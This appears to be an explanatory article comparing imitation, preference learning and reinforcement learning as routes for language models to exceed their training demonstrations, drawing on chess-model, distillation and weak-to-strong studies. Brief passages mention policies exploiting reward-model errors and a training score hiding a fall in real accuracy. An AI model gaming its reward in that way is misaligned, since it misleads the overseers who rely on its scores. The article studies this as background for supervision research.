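# Whether post-training can exceed its demonstrations: imitation, preference learning and reinforcement learning compared

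## What it means to exceed a demonstration, and three ways to train a model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting network is good at continuing text but poor at responding to people. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a freshly pre-trained model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in lists. Post-training is all the training after pre-training, and its purpose is to make the network do what people ask.

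Post-training has three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, which are examples of someone doing the task. Preference learning uses judgements that one output is better than another. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores for outputs the model produces. Researchers working on robots and game-playing programs had already asked whether a learner can become better than the examples it learned from, and the same question now applies to language models. The answer depends on the form of training, and at least as much on what "better than the examples" means.

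### Three objectives for one task

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer customers whose parcels have not arrived. It has a few thousand old examples, each pairing a customer's message x with a clerk's reply y. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model is called a policy, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible reply y to a message x.

SFT adjusts the network so that the clerks' replies become likely. It minimises

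L(SFT) = −E[log π(y | x)], averaged over the pairs (x, y) in the demonstrations.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Training therefore raises the probability of the token the clerk wrote at each position. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the distribution of the demonstrations and that of the model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimum is therefore exact imitation, in which the model produces each reply as often as the clerks did, including replies that contain mistakes.

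For preference learning the shop shows a supervisor two replies to the same message and asks which is better. Nobody has to write the ideal reply or put a number on one. The usual next step is to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r(x, y). The scores have to predict the supervisor's choices, and the link between the two is a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one,

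P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises

L(pref) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by 2, its chance is 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so it doesn't cap a score at that of the best reply in the data. A reward model can rate a new reply above every reply in its training data, though the new reply may not deserve that rating.

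In RL the model writes the replies. Each one gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model, or from a mechanical check such as whether the tracking number in the reply matches the shop's records. An on-policy sample is a reply drawn from the model as it stands at that moment of training, as opposed to one from a fixed file. The objective, in the form most work on language models uses, is to maximise

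E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

Here π₀ is the base model, meaning the model before this step of training. The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own replies. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves probability onto replies that the base model rarely gives. β sets the weight of the penalty. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that developers use the penalty because a reward model has errors, and a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit them. The penalty keeps the policy close to the language it learned in pre-training and SFT.

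Some methods train a policy directly on preference pairs. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), so it needs no separate reward model or fresh samples. Its performance depends on how well the fixed pairs cover the task. Bista notes that carefully tuned RL can do better than DPO on harder preference data, especially where on-policy exploration matters.

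SFT and RL are more similar than this suggests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the SFT update as an RL update in which an output is rewarded only if it matches the demonstration exactly. The reward is one divided by the probability the model gave that output. A reply better than the clerk's therefore gets no reward, just like a rude one, which is the main reason people suspect that imitation can't exceed its demonstrations.

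### Five standards

A claim that a model "exceeds its data" can mean at least five things.

- Its average output is better than the average demonstration.
- It is better than the best single demonstrator, the one person or program with the highest average.
- Its one answer is better than the best of many samples from the base model, where a reliable judge does the picking.
- It solves problems beyond the reach of the base model, which is the set of problems the base model solves at least once in a stated number of samples.
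- It is better than the best human, whether or not that person contributed a demonstration.

A model can exceed its demonstrations in one of these senses without doing so in the others. A model trained on games between beginners could beat all of them and still lose to any club player. A model could also outperform the best human at some task while solving only problems that its base model already solved on rare attempts.

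Many disputes about post-training come from mixing the standards. Verma's own experiments are a small case of it. RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Someone who wants a reliable assistant would call this progress. Someone who wants new abilities would call it a loss, and both would be right about the same model. (The usual measure here is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.)

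Li and Liu object that experimenters often compare SFT on ordinary demonstrations with RL that uses a checker and many samples per problem, then credit the whole difference to RL. The difference may arise because the demonstrations lacked the rare successes that the checker picked out. They argue that it would be fairer to compare RL with SFT on samples that the same checker has selected. They consider a comparison ill-defined if it leaves out where the demonstrations came from.

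### Four replies and their probabilities

Suppose the clerks' replies to one message fall into three kinds, and a fourth kind is possible but no clerk has ever written it. Suppose also that SFT has produced a model that imitates the clerks exactly, and that RL starts from this model.

| Reply | Base probability | Quality | Probability after RL, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 |
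| Apologises and gives the tracking link | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Finds the parcel and books a new delivery | 0.01 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Notices a wrong address on file and corrects it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that imitates the clerks exactly has the same average quality as they do, 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.205. More demonstrations from the same clerks would not change that average.

The last column comes from the KL-penalised objective, with quality as the reward. For a single message one can solve it with a Lagrange multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero gives

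r(y) − β·[log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1] − λ = 0,

and hence

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

At its optimum, training multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescales. With β = 0.2, the factors are 1 for the apology, about 12 for the tracking link and about 148 for the rebooking. The products are 0.60, 4.75 and 1.48, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table, which add up to slightly more than one because of rounding. Average quality rises to about 0.56. The whole gain comes from the reward, since no clerk wrote anything new.

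The optimum does not put all its probability on the rebooking because the KL penalty would outweigh the gain in quality. A policy that always booked a new delivery would have quality 1, but its KL divergence from the base model would be log 100, or 4.6, giving a penalty of 0.92 at β = 0.2. Its net value would be 0.08, lower than the base model's 0.205. The rebooking becomes more likely than the tracking link when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the 39-to-1 odds against it, which happens once β drops below about 0.14. At β = 0.1 the rebooking has 79% of the probability and average quality is 0.89. Li and Liu conclude that a sudden, large jump on a benchmark can come from reweighting alone, among answers the model could already give.

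The address correction stays at zero for every β, since any factor times zero is zero.

At β = 0.2, the trained model easily beat the average demonstration. It also narrowly beat the best of eight samples from the base model, which averages 0.53 when a perfect judge chooses. But if the 1% of rebookings all come from one excellent clerk in a hundred, who writes nothing else, that clerk averages 1, far above the model. The model also gives no reply that the base model could not already give. Nobody can beat a perfect clerk on a single message, but across many messages different clerks may be best at different things. A model that picks up each clerk's best replies could then outperform every one of them.

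### Why reweighting needs sampling

The formula assumes that the reward of every possible reply is known. A training run reveals rewards only for the replies it samples, usually a handful per message. The chance that eight samples from the base model include at least one rebooking is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the best reply sampled is the tracking link or something worse, and training makes that reply more likely. An even chance of sampling at least one rebooking takes 69 samples, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Some of the probability that training adds to the tracking link may also come from the rebooking, so the best reply can become rarer before it is ever sampled.

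The remedy is exploration, which means producing outputs that differ from the usual ones so that training can find better ones and reward them. The simplest way is to draw more samples. Another is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random when high and closer to always choosing the most likely output when low. If we treat each reply as a single choice, the model draws reply y at temperature τ with probability proportional to p(y)^(1/τ). Real systems apply this rule token by token. At τ = 2, the probability of the rebooking reply rises from 1% to nearly 7%, and eight samples then include it about 42% of the time. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. Near τ = 0, the model always sends the bare apology, which is the most common reply and also the worst.

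Changing the temperature doesn't help with the address correction, because its probability stays zero at every temperature. But real language models seldom give any string of tokens a probability of exactly zero, and Li and Liu conclude that strict impossibility is the wrong test. They propose "accessible support" instead, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling, search and training. If the address correction had a probability of one in a trillion, the difference from zero would not matter in training. Successes on long tasks can easily be this rare. If a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each right one time in ten, it will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. Rewarding the final result is then no help by itself. The model has to generate its attempts differently, through search that keeps promising partial solutions,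 rewards for useful steps, or tools that bring in outside information.

This is why RL and exploration are hard to separate in practice. For Verma, the appeal of RL is that a model may come upon a strategy that appears in no demonstration, such as a more precise search query or an extra check, and training will then reinforce it. Finding such a strategy is harder than reinforcing it. In Verma's own runs, which used one or a few processors and fairly small models, RL mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

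### The claim that imitation cannot exceed its demonstrators

Verma states the common view without qualification, writing that a model trained to imitate can "at best, become as good as the demonstrator". The book's main example is a search agent trained on thousands of traces in which people searched, found the results thin and searched again. On a real question, the agent searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. The example is good evidence that imitation can fall short of the demonstrator, but weaker evidence that it cannot exceed the demonstrator.

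The view is older than language models. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) began *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* by criticising the methods then used for robots and video games on these grounds. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, typically looked for one that made the demonstrator appear nearly perfect, so a mediocre demonstrator led to a mediocre policy. They found the same flaw in behaviour cloning. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, an undated personal essay, Wei accepts that imitation can help a model reach its first successes but argues that beating the teacher takes on-policy RL, because a model's strengths differ from a human's and it should therefore learn from its own attempts.

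Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, compare models with the best human, although they are often read as saying the same thing. They argue that imitating humans, in isolation, "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data. A model could therefore outperform all of its demonstrators without contradicting their claim.

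*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the narrower version for a setting in which one of k experts, picked at random, labels each input. An exact imitator gives each output the average of the probabilities that the k experts give it. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards and cannot exceed that of the best expert.

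The argument is valid, but its assumptions can easily fail. It assumes that the model samples from exactly the distribution it learned, at temperature 1, and that every expert is equally likely to answer every input. Zhang and colleagues concede that an imitator might outperform the experts without the second assumption. People on an internet forum tend to answer questions they know something about, so a perfect imitation of the whole forum could plausibly answer more questions correctly than any one member. Real imitators are also inexact, which can make them worse than the experts. Jiang and colleagues note a long-known weakness of behaviour cloning, which is that a model's errors compound once it reaches situations the demonstrations do not cover.

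Li and Liu respond to the view that SFT is "only imitation" by considering what it imitates. They accept that SFT cannot discover a behaviour missing from its demonstrations. But the loss is the same wherever the demonstrations come from, and they can come from a long search, a stronger model, or the few samples in a thousand that passed a test. Copying these can make a model much more capable than it was before. Whether that counts as exceeding the demonstrator depends on who the demonstrator is. For a filtered set of the model's own samples, it is probably the model and the filter together.

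Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) challenge the view in a different way in *Beyond Imitation*. They prove that the SFT objective is a special case of a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. They then extract that reward and train on it with RL, and the resulting models outperform the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. So plain SFT leaves some of the information in demonstrations unused. However, the paper does not compare the new models with the people or systems that wrote the demonstrations, so it does not refute the claim about demonstrators.

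That claim is best taken as a hypothesis about trained systems. A model trained only to imitate demonstrators of known and limited skill would refute it by outperforming the best of them at their own task.

### Checking a model that is better than its examples

Whether a model can exceed its demonstrations affects how people can supervise it. As long as the clerks set the standard, the shop can check the model by comparing its replies with theirs and looking more closely at any that depart from the clerks' practice. Once the model is better than the clerks, a departure may be an improvement or a mistake, so somebody has to judge the reply itself.

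People can often judge work they could not have produced, which is known as the generation-verification gap. But Silver and Sutton argue that using human judgement as a reward also limits a model, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would rather base rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program or tensile strength for a new material.

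Measured scores can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma had an answer key that revealed the drop, but a supervisor with only the training score would have missed it.

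## Chess: a model trained only on weak players' games

Chess is well suited to testing the claim that imitation cannot exceed its demonstrators. Chess sites rate every player, so a researcher can train a model only on weak players' games and then check whether it plays better than all of them. On Lichess, a site that publishes its games, a player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it rises more after a win against a much stronger opponent. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports a mean rating of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

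Zhang and colleagues ran this test with three models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, each named after the highest player rating allowed in its training games. Two of the three achieved what they call "transcendence", meaning that a model performs better on average than the best expert in its data.

### How the models learned and how strong they became

Each ChessFormer is a transformer with 50 million parameters, a small version of the kind of network behind large language models. The training games came from Lichess's records for January to October 2023, about a billion games before the rating cap. The model learned to predict the next character in the text of each game, written in standard notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It was given the moves and the result, but no ratings, rewards, rules or view of the board, so it had to work out the position from the moves.

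Zhang and colleagues rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a leading chess program with adjustable strength. They first had three of its levels play several hundred games against bots on Lichess. These games put the levels' ratings at 1552, 1842 and 2142, give or take 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

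At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although another passage of the paper gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. ChessFormer 1000 learned from players in roughly the weakest 5% on the site but played at about the site's average. By the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95% of the points. The two models exceeded the rating caps on their training games only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

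No ChessFormer played the people in its training data, so the comparison depends on games against Stockfish and the bots. A gap of 450 or 500 points is too large for that to explain. The rating cap applies to every player in the data, so the two models are stronger than the best demonstrator, not just the average one. The models played no games during training, so exploration did not contribute to their strength.

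### How low temperature becomes a vote

The proof that an exact imitator only matches its experts' average applies only if the model samples its moves from the probabilities it learned. Lowering the temperature τ below 1 violates this condition because it increases the ratios between the probabilities. If one move has probability 0.40 and another 0.12, the first is 3.3 times as likely as the second at τ = 1 and about 170,000 times as likely at τ = 0.1.

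The most likely move is the one with the most combined support among the players, so always choosing it amounts to holding a vote. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning move only needs more support than any other. They prove that if a model that always follows the vote outperforms the best expert, the same model also does so at any sufficiently low temperature.

### Five players and one position

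Suppose five players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. Averaged over the five players, the best move has a probability of 0.40 and each blunder has 0.60/5 = 0.12. A model that imitates this distribution exactly plays the best move 40% of the time, while a model that always chooses the most probable move plays it every time.

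If all five favour the same blunder, the average gives that blunder 0.60. The vote then always picks the blunder, and the model is worse than every player it learned from. The table shows how often the model finds the best move in these two cases and two in between.

| Players sharing a blunder | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 69% | 100% |
| Three | 40% | 50% | 100% |
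| Four | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| All five | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The vote still avoids the blunder when three players share the same bad habit, but not when four do. With three, the blunder has a probability of 0.36. The last row corresponds to the clerks in the earlier example, who mostly sent a bare apology.

Low temperature would also ruin a model trained on any one of these players, because each player's likeliest move is a blunder. It's the variety among the players that saves the vote. One demonstrator can be enough if the mistakes are random. Zhang and colleagues prove this for an expert who usually gives the best answer and otherwise picks any answer at random, since no single mistake then becomes common. (A strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels can also exceed its source, though the weaker model's mistakes need not be random.)

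Unlike in the example, most positions in real games after about move 15 have never occurred before, so no player in the data has chosen a move in them. The model has to generalise from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that its internal representations of games reflected which side was winning, which makes such generalisation plausible.

### Where the gain came from

Zhang and colleagues also measured how low temperature affected individual moves. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at τ = 0.001 against Stockfish's level 1. For every move in those games, they drew 100 alternatives at τ = 1 from the same position and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison for τ = 0.75.

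| Temperature | Stockfish's best move | Among its best three | Among its best five | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move. The model made about 38 moves a game, so these small gains can add up to a jump of several hundred rating points. Temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few, lowering it raised the estimated chance of winning by more than five points. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing sensibly until one serious blunder. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model settles on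 the move that avoids this loss.

Part of the rating gain could come from fewer illegal moves. A model that writes its moves as text can produce illegal ones, and low temperature probably makes these rarer. Lichess does not allow illegal moves, so avoiding them would only bring the model closer to the players it learned from. The better move choices in the table are therefore stronger evidence for the voting explanation than the ratings alone.

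Low temperature also improved the scores of several language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on a reading-comprehension test. Zhang and colleagues did not compare those models with the people who wrote their training text, so this result is evidence that low temperature helps, but not that a model can exceed its demonstrators.

### Why the strongest sources gave no gain

ChessFormer 1500's training data included stronger players' games, but the model did not exceed its 1500 rating cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data was not varied enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, so removing the noise produces play close to a 1500 rating, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated player in the same way.

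To test this, they measured the variety of moves in each dataset by normalised entropy. For a position x with N legal moves, where p(y | x) is the share of players who chose move y, this is

H = −Σ p(y | x)·log₂ p(y | x) / log₂ N.

Normalized entropy, H, is 0 if everyone plays the same move in a position and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. If there are 32 legal moves and players divide evenly among four of them, H is 2/5, or 0.4. Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 per dataset. Average entropy was highest in the games capped at a rating of 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

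The result fits their explanation but only weakly supports it. The measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. Entropy is also the same whether five players all find the best move or all make the same blunder, so it doesn't distinguish agreement on good moves from agreement on bad ones.

Another possibility is that a small network playing blind levels off at about 1500, whatever it learns from. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached about that level despite their different caps. Maia, an older family of chess models, gives some evidence on this. Its nine versions each imitate players in one narrow rating band, from 1100 to 1900, and work from the board position without searching ahead. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the level of its sources.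 They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

Maia 1100, the weakest version, has a Lichess rating of 1459 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which is more than 300 points above the players it imitates. But Maia 1900 is rated 1644 on one Lichess page and 1686 on another, more than 200 points below the players it imitates. These figures are rough, because a bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it. They still suggest that a model's advantage over the players it imitates shrinks as those players get stronger, then becomes a deficit. Maia is given the board position, so blindfold play can't fully explain the deficit. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that moves without searching can probably only approximate the results.

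Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, found a similarly small gain from better examples. A network with 210 million parameters, trained on games between players rated at least 1800, reached 1837 when it always played its highest-scoring legal move. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised it to 1890. Both results are on Stockfish's scale, not Lichess's, so we cannot use them to tell whether the model played better than the players it learned from. Still, training on much stronger players' games added only 53 points. A limit in the network explains ChessFormer 1500's failure at least as well as a lack of variety does.

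### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways an imitator can exceed its sources. The vote is one of them, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, a model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In skill generalisation, it combines knowledge from different people to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

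They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert had its own version of this world, with some facts wrong, and wrote short paragraphs based on it. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts.

In the denoising experiment, every expert was right about the same share of facts and made random mistakes. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature 0. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was the most common. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed near 20%, as the proof predicts.

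In selection, some experts can be more likely than others to answer a given question. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and right 20% of the time about cryptography, and a cryptographer has the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, both score 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, an exact imitator also scores 60%. If each does 90% of the writing on their own field, the imitator scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%, without any change in temperature.

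Abreu and colleagues turn this into a condition for two experts, a and b. Let r_a be a's expected reward on a question and g_a the share of the training text on it that a wrote. The imitator's reward minus a's is g_b·(r_b − r_a), and this must be positive on average for the imitator to beat a. It must beat b too, and adding the two requirements gives

E[(r_a − r_b)·(g_a − g_b)] > 0.

So whoever knows more about a question must, on the whole, also write more about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer knew more and wrote more about both fields, the condition would hold, but the imitator would still do worse than the lawyer.

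Experts also need to keep to their own subjects, because non-experts often share the same misconceptions. Suppose one lawyer and nine other people write equally often about a point of law, and the nine all make the same mistake. The wrong answer then has 90% of the probability, and lowering the temperature to zero makes the model always give it. If the lawyer writes 20 comments for every one by each of the others, the right answer has 20/29 of the probability, or 69%, and the model gives that answer instead.

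Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the graph. An expert stated a fact with probability α·s + (1 − α), where s was the expert's chance of being right about that cluster. Experts never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about when α was 1. When α was 0.8, they stated one in five of the facts in those clusters, which is a large number of facts for an expert who knows almost nothing. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it was close to perfect at both levels of knowledge.

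Some evidence suggests that chess models estimate players' skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, estimated White's rating from a model's internal activations with an average error of 150 points, though most players in the data fell within a range of only 350. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model's estimate of skill influences its choice of move. Such a model could play more like the stronger players in its data, but imitating a 1000-rated player more faithfully would not raise its rating to 1500.

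### Combining facts that no one expert knows

To test skill generalisation, Abreu and colleagues used questions that take two steps to answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another which award that writer received, while nobody knows which award the film's writer received. They trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts whose halves both belonged to one expert, then tested it on two-step facts whose halves belonged to different experts.

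The model got 34% of these questions right. Always giving the most common answer of the right kind would get 20%. Training on varied wordings of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate person or thing before answering raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that naming the intermediate first reduces the problem to selection, because some expert knows each step.

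They attribute the ability to combine facts to a preference for simple solutions. A model that memorises needs an entry for every two-step fact, while one that combines needs an entry for every single fact plus a fixed overhead. Combining is therefore simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than that overhead. With 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, combining may well have been simpler here, but the network's score of 34% suggests that it had only partly learned to do so.

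These answers were new to every expert, but they followed from facts already in the training text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery".

### Fewer errors, but no new solutions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) write in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that such a model also combines its experts' strengths into "novel, superior strategies". But the evidence for combining knowledge comes from the invented facts, not from chess. Their own experiments also show that an imitator can generalize unevenly. They trained a network to copy Stockfish's choices and left out of its training data any position with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens. On those positions, 97% of its moves were legal, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, compared with 56% on ordinary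 positions.

Zhang and colleagues claim only to have observed the removal of errors. They say their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not devise, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. ChessFormer 1000 may play a whole game that no 1000-rated player could have played, because it avoids so many of their blunders. But if all of those players overlook a strong move, the model assigns it almost no probability, and lowering the temperature makes the model even less likely to play it.

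## Copying a stronger model and copying a weaker one

The chess models learned from many players, whose different mistakes partly cancelled out. A language model often learns from a single other language model. This is called distillation, and the model being copied is the teacher and the model copying it is the student. Two experiments from 2023 seem to conflict. Students that copied a much stronger teacher stayed far below it, while students that copied a much weaker teacher outperformed it. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, without rewards or exploration.

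### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers thought that open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model, trained this way, had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's open model LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They collected ChatGPT outputs already online, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing site, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained the models on amounts of this data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

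About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. More training data did not raise the ratings much further. But the copies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on three tests with known answers: exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and factual questions about Wikipedia topics (Natural Questions).

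Gudibande and colleagues also fine-tuned on only a narrower dataset of 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | Base model | After broad ChatGPT data | After 6,000 narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow examples closed 5 points of the 14-point gap between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the larger model. The broad data widened the gap, despite having more than ten times as many examples. The format of the answers may explain part of both changes. The test accepts only an exact match, so a model trained on long chats may be marked wrong for giving the right name inside a paragraph. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drops to a mismatch between conversational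 training data and the benchmarks. Since 6,000 questions can cover only a small part of Wikipedia, much of the benefit of the narrow examples probably came from practice at giving short factual answers.

The crowd workers missed the gap because the copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the copy trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. In one example, a copy answered a technical question about reinforcement learning in ChatGPT's style, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. The copies also produced less toxic text than the base models because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does.

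Using a larger base model raised the test scores steadily, unlike adding more ChatGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly trains a model to bring out what it learned in pre-training. They therefore warn that if the teacher's answers contain facts the student lacks, training on them may teach the student to guess.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

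In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied the opposite case, a stronger model copying a weaker one. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then used it to label new examples and kept its mistakes. The paper then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. It also fine-tuned the large model separately on the correct labels, to set a ceiling for its performance. All the models were pre-trained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

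Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels, and the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%. It would be zero if the large model trained on the small model's labels only matched the small model, and 100% if it did as well as it does with correct labels.

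| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best simple remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | A clear improvement, especially for larger students |
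| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | A gain of about 10–20% |

The language tasks were 22 datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle, and the reward-modelling task used human comparisons collected for training ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues used a different remedy for each task. For language tasks, they added a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. For chess, they used a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, ignoring which ones people preferred. None of these methods worked well on all three tasks.

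In nearly every pairing, the student outperformed its supervisor, which was its only demonstrator for the task, so imitation exceeded its demonstrations. But the student usually did much worse than the same large model trained on correct labels.

The students also copied many mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 600 of 1,000 two-answer questions. A student keeps 550 of the right answers and corrects 200 of the 400 wrong ones, so it scores 750. It also agrees with its supervisor on 750 questions, made up of the 550 right answers it kept and the 200 mistakes it copied. Agreement higher than the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a sign of copied errors, and Burns and colleagues often found it with plain fine-tuning. With the confidence term, agreement in a few settings fell below the student's accuracy, which on two-answer questions happens only when the student corrects more than half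 of the supervisor's mistakes.

### How much comes from the base model

The two experiments are consistent with each other if fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. LLaMA could not answer questions whose answers it had never learned, however good its teacher was. The large models in the GPT-4 family already had the abilities needed for the language tasks, and mediocre labels were enough to indicate which task to do.

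Burns and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. On seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on many tasks. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or grammar, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% on the base model, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. The probe reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on the weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the activations.

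The supervisor's mistakes were less likely to cancel out than the chess players' mistakes. All the labels came from one model, and its errors depended on the question, so they were harder to average away than random slips. Cancelling alone would also not explain why larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though the larger ones had more capacity to copy them.

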